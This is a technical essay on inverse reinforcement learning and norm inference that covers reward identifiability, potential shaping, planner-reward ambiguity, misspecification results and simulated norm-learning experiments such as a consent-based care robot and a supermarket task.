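If the observer assumes only that the robot acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Rawat and Rust describe how Ng and Russell addressed this in 2000 by looking for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. A Boltzmann-rational model rules out the zero reward without requiring a margin, because a robot with zero reward would turn right only half the time.

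Many candidates remain. A reward of 2 with α = 1 also gives 88%, and so does a reward of 10 with α = 0.2, because a larger reward can be offset by assuming more noise. Adding 5 to the reward for every move doesn't change the robot's behaviour either, because it collects the extra 5 whatever it does. But this holds only if the robot cannot affect how long the task lasts, a condition that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) states explicitly. Suppose the task ended when the robot entered the office, and every move earned an extra 1. The robot could then collect 2 and stop, or move between the hallway and the kitchen forever and collect a discounted total of 10.

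The least obvious candidates come from potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. Let the kitchen have a potential of 10 and the other rooms 0. The robot still earns 1 for entering the office, but it now earns 9 for entering the kitchen and loses 10 on leaving it. Anyone reading this reward might think the robot loved the kitchen. Yet the loss comes one step after the gain, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. Turning left is still worth 4.26 and turning right 5.26. The same cancellation happens along every route in every MDP, and leaves only the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change.

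*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between the values of the available actions, so raising all of them equally doesn't change behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that behaviour identifies a reward on states and actions only up to a potential, even when the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount and how the world works. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for moves that never occur can take any value. Researchers often use a convention, such as fixing the sum of the rewards, to pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. This makes the answer unique, but the demonstrator's own reward may be a different one.

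If the reward is restricted to depend only on the state, behaviour can identify it up to a constant, provided that the connections between states meet a certain condition. The three rooms do not meet this condition. The robot's only choice is between the kitchen and the office, so its choices reveal how much more it values one than the other. It passes through the hallway on every other move whatever it does, so its behaviour cannot reveal how much it values the hallway.

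### The robot that gets everything backwards

All this assumes that the observer knows how the robot turns what it wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and has to find the right pair among those with p(R) = π.

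Any reward at all belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Three pairs are especially simple:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores the reward and follows π;
- a reward of 1 for exactly what the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the worst immediate reward.

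Every sensible pair of a planner p and a reward R also has an opposite pair that produces the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p with the reward −R behaves exactly like p with R. The robot that turns right may be rewarded for entering the office and plan well, or it may be penalised for entering and plan so badly that it goes there anyway. The two robots would act alike in every building, so watching for longer or in more places cannot distinguish them.

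Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Any program for a pair can be turned into a program for π with a little extra code, by running the planner on the reward. A little more code turns π into any of the three simple pairs above, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair of all. Turning a sensible pair into its mirror image takes only two minus signs. (The argument needs a programming language that can express these steps briefly. In a contrived language, the right pair could be the shortest.)

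They also conjecture that a pair matching human judgements of what is rational would be much longer than the three simple ones, because human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include facts like that. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and even within one person when the questions come in a different order. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not single out the sensible pair, which would tie with the simple ones and still tie with its own mirror image.

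Acting cautiously does not protect an agent that cannot narrow down the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that, for any policy the agent adopts, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Standard IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The problem is serious for refiners who want to learn people's biases together with their values, as many critics of Boltzmann-rationality ask. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that such a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot come from observation. They do not think this makes the task hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough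 to rule out the backwards robot, although it does not distinguish a considered choice from a habit the person regrets.

Most of the proposed replacements need assumptions of the same kind. Adding memory does not remove this need, since the proof allows the state to contain the whole history. In norm inference, a person who tries to obey a rule φ acts just like one who tries to break the rule "not φ". Preference comparisons are behaviour too, and someone who always picked the option they liked less would give the same answers as someone with the opposite tastes. Behavioural cloning does not need these assumptions, because it does not infer what the person wants. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a person's mistakes from actions that serve their aims, and it copies both.

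### Small errors in the behaviour model

Any behaviour model that an observer does assume will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which errors the three standard models tolerate. In these models, the demonstrator is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises causal entropy, which means that it gives up some reward to keep its choices varied. They judge success by whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, by whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

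| Assumed demonstrator | What behaviour fixes if the assumption is right | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The best policies, if the demonstrator uses every best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | Any, if every action has some chance and the best are likeliest | A wrong α only |
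| Maximises causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

The robot illustrates the first two rows. If it turns left even once, an observer who assumes the robot is optimal must conclude that left and right are equally good. If the observer assumes Boltzmann errors with α = 1 when the true value is 2, the office seems to be worth 2 instead of 1, but the ranking of policies stays the same. If the robot instead turns the wrong way 12% of the time however much is at stake, an observer using the Boltzmann model still learns that the office is better, but the inferred size of the difference is unrelated to the true size. In a larger building, where the robot must weigh several such differences against each other, the inferred ranking of policies can be wrong.

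None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount. Suppose the robot discounts at 0.88 per step and the observer assumes 0.9. Multiplying the kitchen's potential by ten gives a candidate reward of 90 for entering the kitchen, −100 for leaving it and 1 for entering the office. This reward fits the robot's turns perfectly under the observer's assumption. But at the robot's real discount, a trip to the kitchen is worth 90 − 0.88 × 100 = 2 and a trip to the office only 1, so the reward favours the wrong room. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount would produce the same reversal. The models are also not robust to errors about how actions change the world.

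In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount would yield a nearly correct reward. They overturned this guess a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which concludes that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They compare rewards using a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies alike. The distance between the numbers would be misleading, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for entering the office are very close but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate also criticise an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

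These are worst cases. A learner that preferred small rewards, or rewards for only a few things, would never choose 90 and −100 when a reward of 1 for the office fits as well. Skalse and Abate acknowledged in 2023 that their negative results may not hold when the observer can rule out most rewards in advance. For example, if only one move carries any reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are best. People who favour refining inverse reinforcement learning can reasonably say that real learners have such preferences built in. But a preference for simple rewards helps only to the extent that it matches what people want, and behaviour can't confirm that it does.

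In a blog post on misspecified models, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe more ordinary errors, which they sort by whether the observer misunderstands the person's available actions, information or long-term plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their password might seem to enjoy resetting it. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the software that labels the video has to classify the reflex as an action or not. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the same problem in travel data, where a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the recorded state leaves out.

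Their worked example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random errors. After she has relaxed for six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would either start at once or never start. When she finally does the work, the model treats the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it began. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight the immediate present, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

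The second model is a success for refinement, but it also contains a judgement of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe, because it treats the delay as a lapse and not as part of what Alice wants. Most people would agree with that judgement, and Alice might too, but nine days of behaviour do not show that it is correct.

Long-term plans are harder still. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the first model. A learner that selects for predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to reply that the details of how the person works would reveal the goal,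 but they point out that in language modelling, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better for a long time than models that included it.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Observers can also go wrong by assuming that the demonstrator already knows what it likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that their film viewer with no regret may not reveal how much better the best genre is. Suppose the viewer picks a thriller on the first evening and never watches anything else. The viewer has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and other films nothing, or if all films are worth the same. The record is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the gap is wrong in at least one of them, by an amount that does not shrink as the evenings go by. Finding the best genre is much easier. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer guess each evening that the last genre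 the viewer chose is the best. The total loss from these guesses can exceed the viewer's own total loss by at most 1.

If the viewer is Boltzmann-rational instead, the observer can calculate the differences between genres. If p(a) is how often the viewer ends up choosing genre a, then

R(a) − R(b) = (1/α) ln(p(a)/p(b)).

Suppose α = 1 and the viewer settles at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries. Then thrillers are worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3 (about 1.10) more than documentaries. If α is really 2, both gaps are half as large.

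Abdel Sadek and colleagues split the observer's error into two parts. One part comes from estimating the viewer's choice probabilities from a finite record, and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of evenings. The other comes from the viewer's mistaken estimates early on, and shrinks as fast as the viewer learns. Their bound divides both parts by the probability of the rarest choice, so the observer needs a very long record if there is a genre the viewer hardly ever picks. The guarantee holds only once the viewer has tried every genre.

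The positive result therefore depends heavily on what the demonstrator happens to be like. The observer also has to know α. When choices have later consequences, the method recovers the values of actions but not the rewards behind them, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a Boltzmann-rational learner is not a realistic model of a person, because it must eventually estimate every value perfectly. A demonstrator who quickly finds the best option and sticks to it is closer to what most IRL researchers would call an expert, but teaches the observer least about the other options.

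### Recovering a machine from behaviour

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove that a finite amount of history is enough for a learner to find the memory as well as the reward, although this seems much harder than finding the reward alone. The learner sees the states and the events but not the rewards or the node of the reward machine, and it knows how likely the demonstrator is to take each action after each sequence of events.

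If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the method infers that those histories must have led to different nodes. The coffee robot usually turns right in the hallway after visiting the kitchen and left after visiting the office, so its machine must have at least two nodes. Each such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint. A solver then looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints, and ordinary IRL infers the rewards.

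Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² provide every constraint that longer ones could, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For the coffee robot, with three rooms and at most two nodes, this length is 12. The limit holds because, when the true machine and a candidate run side by side, each step has a combination of a room, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate. There are only |S| × u² combinations, so any longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if the candidate is wrong about a long history, it is also wrong about one within the limit.

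The bound can be much larger than necessary. In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. The bound was 256 steps, but histories of length 6 were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

Another test shows what the theorem leaves out. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases, the robot's later actions did not affect its reward, so it moved at random, and an observer could not tell success from failure. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted its behaviour. When Shehab and colleagues limited the machines to three nodes, only one fitted, apart from copies with renamed nodes, and it was smaller than the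 true one.

This loss follows from how the theorem defines success. The theorem guarantees a machine that produces the same behaviour in the same world, so two nodes that never lead to different behaviour count as one. Ordinary IRL offers the same kind of partial recovery. The loss does no harm in that world, but it could matter in another, for example if the robot could undo its mistake there.

The same bound holds for the 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues, which must also learn the event labels. On the patrol task, the method recovered the machine and the grouping of cells into rooms. It found 36 solutions, which differed only in names. Choosing histories that split the remaining candidates cut the number of pairs it had to compare from 414 million to about 290,000. So in principle, a designer does not have to supply the event labels. But both papers assume that the observer knows the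 exact probability of each of the demonstrator's actions after every history up to the required length. In recorded human behaviour, most histories occur once or never.

### Rules have their own spare candidates

The tenant who always pays the rent satisfies the rule that whenever rent falls due, the tenant pays then or later. The same record satisfies the rule that whenever rent falls due, the tenant pays or sets fire to the building then or later. In general, behaviour that satisfies φ also satisfies "φ or ψ" for every ψ. A formula that is always true fits any behaviour, just as the zero reward does. Narrower rules can also fit. If the tenant paid on a Friday each time, the record fits a rule that requires payment on Fridays. A formula that listed everything the tenant did would fit perfectly, but it would be as useless as a reward of 1 for exactly those actions.

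Shehab and colleagues call the problem of learning formulas in linear temporal logic "inherently ill-posed" and note that researchers narrow it down by, for example, using templates for the formula. Norm inference compares the demonstrator with an agent acting at random, which rules out the formula that is always true. The comparison is less effective at ruling out a version of the payment rule that also allows arson. If random behaviour satisfied the payment rule 10% of the time, it might satisfy the version that allows arson 10.1% of the time, and the two rules would score almost the same.

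A preference for shorter formulas picks the right rule here, so simplicity is more useful than it was for planners and rewards. But it also removes real exceptions that never came up. Perhaps the real norm is that the tenant pays unless the landlord has waived the rent. If no landlord in the data waived the rent, the waiver and the arson have the same support, and the shorter formula omits both.

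A person who reads the candidates would immediately keep the waiver and delete the arson. This is a good reason to want readable rules, but it supports the critics' argument about accountability better than their argument about learning, because the reader supplies the missing information. A reader could do the same for a small reward machine.

### How much recovery is enough

Refiners can reply to all of this that a learned reward only has to be good enough for its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, every reward that fits its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the world and the discount stay the same. The strange kitchen reward and the plain office reward therefore rank every possible plan in those three rooms in the same order,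 so a helper that used either one there would serve the robot equally well.

The guarantee is weaker for an optimal demonstrator, whose behaviour reveals which policies are best but almost never how the others rank. If a robot always turns right towards the office, the kitchen might be nearly as good to it or a hundred times worse. Knowing the best policies is enough for a helper that can carry out the best plan exactly, but not for one that has to choose between two flawed plans.

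The guarantee no longer holds when the world changes. Suppose the robot moves to a building where it can stay in the kitchen. Nobody has seen it stay there, so the data don't determine the reward for staying, and a learner might set that reward to 0. Under the strange reward, entering the kitchen and staying there is then worth 9, while going back and forth to the office is worth 5.26, so the helper would send the robot to the kitchen and leave it there. Skalse and Abate prove that this danger exists for any change in how actions lead to states, even a small change in a single state. For every true reward, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new world as their measure allows.

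More varied data can close this gap. If the observer had also seen the robot leave the kitchen in a building where it could stay, that would have ruled out the strange reward with 0 for staying. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 theorem that if the demonstrator acts in environments that differ enough, the learned reward transfers to new ones even though the observer never fully identifies it. Varied data also works for rules, since seeing a single tenant whose landlord waived the rent would reveal the exception.

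So the answer is convincing for a warehouse robot that learns from skilled operators and then works in the same warehouse. It is also convincing for imitation, where the learned reward only has to help reproduce the behaviour and need not be what the demonstrator wants. It is much less convincing for Russell's larger hope of teaching machines what people value, because a machine would have to act in situations that nobody has demonstrated and learn from people whose mistakes nobody can model exactly. Observing people in more environments would reduce the first difficulty, but it would not reveal which of their choices were mistakes. This is true whether the machine stores its conclusions as rewards or as rules.

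## Simulated tests of norm inference against inverse reinforcement learning

In a simulation, experimenters write the demonstrator's reward or norm themselves, so they can check a learner's answer against the truth. Kasenberg, Scheutz and their colleagues at Tufts have used simulations to argue that norm inference can succeed where IRL fails. Their programs learn simple rules from behaviour, but norm inference does not beat IRL on a task that needs memory in any of the tests. In the main test, about a patient's consent, IRL failed for a reason other than the need for memory.

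### How norm inference scores a rule

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes the algorithm. It translates a candidate rule in linear temporal logic, such as G clean ("the room is always clean"), into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that accepts or rejects an endless sequence of events as a whole. To be accepted, a sequence must keep returning to certain nodes of the automaton and eventually stay away from certain others. The automaton needs this condition to handle rules like F clean ("the room is clean now or later"), because a robot can put off cleaning forever without breaking the rule at any particular moment.

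The algorithm then pairs the automaton with the MDP, as in the construction for reward machines, and lets the demonstrator keep or suspend the rule at every step. The automaton reads the latest events if the demonstrator keeps the rule, and otherwise ignores them and stays at the same node. Each suspension adds a penalty of 1, discounted like a reward. The violation cost of a record is the smallest total penalty for which the steps that were not suspended satisfy the rule.

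Suppose a room is dirty for three steps and clean ever after. The way to satisfy G clean with the smallest penalty is to skip those three steps. With a discount of 0.99, that penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. A room that stays dirty forever has a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum possible. A score that only measured whether the demonstrator kept the rule would be the same for both rooms.

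The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the record ends. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this is probably wrong, but assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to obey the candidate rule would make every candidate look better than the evidence warrants.

To rule out formulas that are always true, the algorithm subtracts the violation expected from an agent that chooses at random. It can use either a state-based score, based on the states the demonstrator passed through, or an action-based score, based on the demonstrator's choices. For the action-based score, it builds a policy that picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each state-node pair, or among all available actions if the demonstrator never visited that pair, and calculates how much this policy would violate the formula on average.

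The other criterion is length, the number of symbols in the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz keep every Pareto-efficient formula, meaning that no other formula in the same run is both shorter and better at explaining the behaviour. They do not set a fixed trade-off between length and accuracy.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Kasenberg and Scheutz searched with a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It keeps a population of 100 formulas, makes new ones by swapping parts between them and changing parts at random, and favours those that do well on both criteria. They did 20 runs of 50 generations for each score and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

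### A rare success and a dirty room

The first test has a good state and a bad state. The demonstrator can reach the good state only by trying, which works 1% of the time. The true rule is "always good". In three records of ten steps each, the demonstrator tried every time and succeeded once.

The state-based score recovered the true rule in only two of the 20 runs. In the others, the search returned "always false", a rule that nothing can satisfy, which scored about as well because the demonstrator had achieved almost nothing. The action-based score recovered the true rule in all 20 runs. It can distinguish an unlucky demonstrator from an indifferent one, as can IRL, which also evaluates actions by their expected results.

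The second test has a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery, in a world of 77 states and five actions. The robot's rule is to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In every run, with either score, the search returned "the room is always clean" and "it is always true that the room will be clean now or later" instead of this rule. The second returned rule has three symbols, compared with five in the true rule, and it scored slightly better, so the true rule was not Pareto-efficient.

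Kasenberg and Scheutz say "always clean" is arguably the better description, since it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. That is reasonable in this world, but if the robot could also fetch somebody with a broom, the true rule would still require it to vacuum and the shorter ones would not. Again, several rules fit the same behaviour, and here a preference for short formulas made the problem worse.

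The vacuum test took about nine hours on average with the action-based score, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method is certainly intractable for much larger problems. They also say IRL could have handled both tests, probably faster, with rewards for being in the good state and for a clean room. They meant the tests to show that norm inference is viable, which they do for very small worlds.

### When norms conflict

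A single formula is a poor model of someone whose norms sometimes clash. In their work on norm conflicts, Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm its own formula, automaton and weight. At each step, the robot may suspend any norm for a penalty equal to that norm's weight, and it looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

The simulated vacuum cleaner has four norms. It should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to people who are speaking (5), not get damaged (200), and not let anyone get injured (40,000). When it meets a puddle that would damage it, it can wait three steps for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of 2.97, or vacuum at once, for a penalty of 200. It waits, and meanwhile cleans the other room if there is a mess there.

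Broken glass is more urgent because there is a one in eight chance at each step that a person walks in. Ignoring the glass for a single step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can also warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

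This last decision depends heavily on the discount. With a discount of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever would be 200, and the warning would bring the total to about 204. The robot would then vacuum up the glass, even though the person, the glass and the norms were the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that whether future wrongs should count for less is debatable. So explicit norms do not remove the sensitivity to the discount that Skalse and Abate found in IRL, at least when a planner has to trade the norms off against each other. The advantage of explicit norms is that a person who disagrees with the robot can look up the four weights and argue about them.

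Somebody still has to choose those weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, learn them from behaviour instead. The list of norms is given, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with respect to violation cost:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(−β Σ wᵢ Violᵢ(s, a)),

where wᵢ is the weight of norm i, Violᵢ is the expected cost of violating it, and β does the job that α does in IRL. The algorithm adjusts the weights until this model's choices are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves point out the resemblance to IRL. In effect it is IRL with formulas as the features of the reward, so it refines IRL and does not replace it.

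The simulated test of norm inference used a three-by-three grid where a bad cell lies between the starting point and a good cell. The candidate norms were the two real ones, "always be in the good cell" and "never be in the bad cell", and their opposites, which were included as distractors.

| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | What the demonstrator does | Learned weights for the same norms |
|---|---|---|
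| 0.50, 0.50 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes round through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes round by the far edge | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Gives up on the good cell | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly but can be far from the true weights. This is unavoidable, because every pair of weights within a certain range leads to the same route. The fourth case is more worrying because the algorithm gave the remaining weight of 0.066 to the rule against being in the good cell. This implies that the demonstrator disliked being there, when it actually wanted to be there but not enough to take the risk. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error. They expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights.

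Neither norm in this grid depends on the past, so an ordinary reward with one number for each of the two cells would have worked just as well. The running time of both algorithms grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes them impractical for real systems.

### The consent robot

The 2018 paper on norms and the intentional stance contains the test that bears most directly on the dispute. The care robot mentioned earlier should give care if and only if the patient's last signal gave consent. At each step, the patient has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step and which signal, if any, the patient is giving now. This makes six states, and in each the robot can give care or not.

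Kasenberg and colleagues used a planner that knew the norm to produce 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. They ran a standard IRL program on these and let the resulting policy act for another 30 episodes of the same length. They repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the IRL robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of the steps, about as bad as tossing a coin. They argue that this happened because the right action depends on the patient's last signal, which the state usually no longer contains.

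They did not run norm inference on this task, so the experiment is evidence only about IRL. They write that norm inference could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. The norm has 15 symbols, three times as many as the cleaning rule that the search never returned, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length.

### Why IRL failed

It is also weaker evidence about IRL than it seems. The following analysis is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's description of the task.

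The robot can obey the norm by doing what the signal asks when the patient is signalling and otherwise repeating its last action. The norm requires nothing before the first signal. After that, the robot never breaks the norm, because its last action always agrees with the patient's last signal. It needs no separate memory of the signal, because the state already records its last action.

A Markovian reward can make this rule optimal by giving the robot 1 for every action that follows the rule and 0 for any other action. The robot can then receive 1 at every step by following the rule, and any departure reduces its total reward. So IRL could have represented the demonstrated behaviour, as long as its reward could depend on the action as well as the state.

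The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories builds its reward from a set of features. In the experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues used one feature for each of the six states, so the program could learn how good it was to be in a state but not how good it was to take a particular action there.

In this world, that restriction is fatal. Write the state as (c, σ), where c is 1 if the robot has just given care and 0 if it has not, and σ is the patient's current signal, which may be no signal. The robot's action determines the next c. The next σ is random, with the same probabilities whatever the robot does and whatever state it is in. So the advantage of giving care over not giving it is

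Q(s, care) − Q(s, no care) = γ Σ P(σ) [R(1, σ) − R(0, σ)],

where the sum runs over the three possible signals. The current state s does not appear on the right-hand side. Whichever six numbers the program learns, the robot must therefore prefer to give care in every state, or prefer not to in every state, or be indifferent in all of them.

Such a robot can't respond even to a patient who is withdrawing consent at that moment. The signal is in the current state, so responding to it takes no memory. If the limit came from history, the robot could still obey current signals and would go wrong only afterwards.

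The reported error rates fit this explanation. A robot that always gave care would be wrong half the time on average after the first signal. With 30 episodes of 30 steps per trial, its error rates across 500 trials would range from roughly 35% to 65% because the signals vary by chance. An indifferent robot that chose at random at every step would stay much closer to 50%. The published range is 30% to 70%, as one would expect if the program usually learned either to always give care or to never give it.

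This does not show that memoryless rewards work in general, since the three-state counterexample still holds. The reward above is also not a good statement of the norm. If the robot mistakenly gives care after the patient has refused it, then under the rule it keeps giving care until the next signal, five steps away on average, and is rewarded for doing so. A robot that remembered the refusal would stop at once.

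A small change would therefore make the consent robot a real test of memory. The designers could make actions sometimes fail, or leave the last action out of the state. They would also need to give IRL twelve features, one for each combination of state and action. The original demonstrations contain enough information for these features. The first signal comes after about five steps on average, so more than 90% of the demonstrator's steps follow the simple rule even if it acts at random until then.

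### Looking for norms where there are none

Kasenberg and colleagues also tried the reverse, using norm inference to learn from a demonstrator that has a reward but no norm. Their demonstrator moves around a four-by-four grid, and one move in five goes in the wrong direction. Each cell has a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The demonstrator acts optimally for 30 episodes of 30 steps. Norm inference then searches for formulas about which cell the demonstrator is in, and a planner acts on each Pareto-efficient formula.

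Kasenberg and colleagues did this 50 times and plotted the reward from following each learned norm against the demonstrator's reward. The two were close in many cases, so a learner that wrongly assumes a norm can still do well. They take this as support for norm inference as a form of Dennett's intentional stance.

The task suits norm inference, though. When every cell has its own random reward, a good plan is often to go to one of the best cells on the edge and stay there by pushing against the wall. The two-symbol formula "always be in this cell" describes that plan well. But it contains no information about the value of any other cell, so if that cell were blocked, a learner with only the formula would have no basis for choosing another. An inferred reward could at least rank the alternatives, subject to the ambiguities of all inferred rewards.

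Kasenberg and colleagues ran only IRL on the consent robot task, which has a norm, and only norm inference on the grid task, which has a reward. They did not run IRL on the grid because they accept without argument that it works for demonstrators driven by rewards. They present the two tests as a "normative wager", in which norm inference is the safer bet because it can handle demonstrators driven by either norms or rewards. The grid test gives this claim some support, but the consent robot test gives it very little, since IRL had the wrong features and norm inference was not run.

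### Shopping without breaking the rules

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) ran IRL and a rule learner on the same task in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers fetch baskets, take food from shelves and pay at a checkout. Twelve monitors check for violations such as shoplifting, colliding with other shoppers and leaving a cart unattended.

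Their learner is much simpler than norm inference. It watches well-behaved shoppers and records the actions they take in each state in a table. If the shoppers always took the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory there. If they took different actions, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted ones.

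In the main test, the agent only had to walk to the baskets. The store has 437 squares (19 × 23), of which 88 are inaccessible or the goal, leaving 349. Scheutz and Little trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded 1,000 of its trips. From these trips, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares, or 80%.

The learner reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little also ran maximum entropy IRL, a standard version that favours the explanation of the behaviour that assumes the least. It recovered roughly the right reward, 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for every step, but took about 50 hours. They conclude that IRL is infeasible in practice for all but similarly simple tasks.

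The comparison is less favourable to explicit rules than it looks, because the rule learner had 1,000 demonstrations and the ordinary reinforcement learner had none. Those demonstrations came from an expert that had trained for 2,500 episodes, with a penalty of 50 for every violation the monitors reported. So someone had already written the norms into a reward, and the expert had already done the slow part of the learning.

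In four fifths of the squares, the rule learner repeats what the expert did, which is very close to behavioural cloning. A cloned policy would probably also have reached the baskets from the start and without violations, even though it doesn't represent actions as obligatory or forbidden. Scheutz and Little leave that comparison to future work. Without it, the experiment can't show whether the good results came from representing norms or just from copying the expert.

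The paper acknowledges that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one in that square, and a "forbidden" one may just be a detour. A trained expert tends to favour one move in each square whether or not any norm requires it, so turning left at the bread shelf can be labelled obligatory when it is only the expert's usual move.

In a review of norm learning, Alcaraz writes that methods that only observe may struggle to identify prohibitions when everybody complies, because there are no violations to learn from. Scheutz and Little avoid this problem by having the agent treat anything it hasn't seen as forbidden. This works in a deterministic world, where every action has its intended result. But if another shopper pushed the agent to a square that no demonstration had covered, it would have no instructions for getting back. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could fall back on more general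 norms or ask a foundation model.

The 50-hour running time probably reflects this implementation more than IRL itself. With four moves available in each of 437 squares, one update of the whole table involves 1,748 values, and an efficient program on an ordinary computer can do thousands of these updates a second. Norm inference would hardly have been quicker. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz's analysis, the time for each update of the violation cost grows with the square of the number of states. The supermarket has nearly six times as many states as their vacuum world, so a run that took nine hours there would take about twelve days here, before allowing for faster hardware.

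None of this tests the argument about history, because the state in the walking task is just the agent's position and the learner's table is as memoryless as any Markovian reward. The table also replaces IRL in a way that norm inference does not, because it only records regularities in behaviour.

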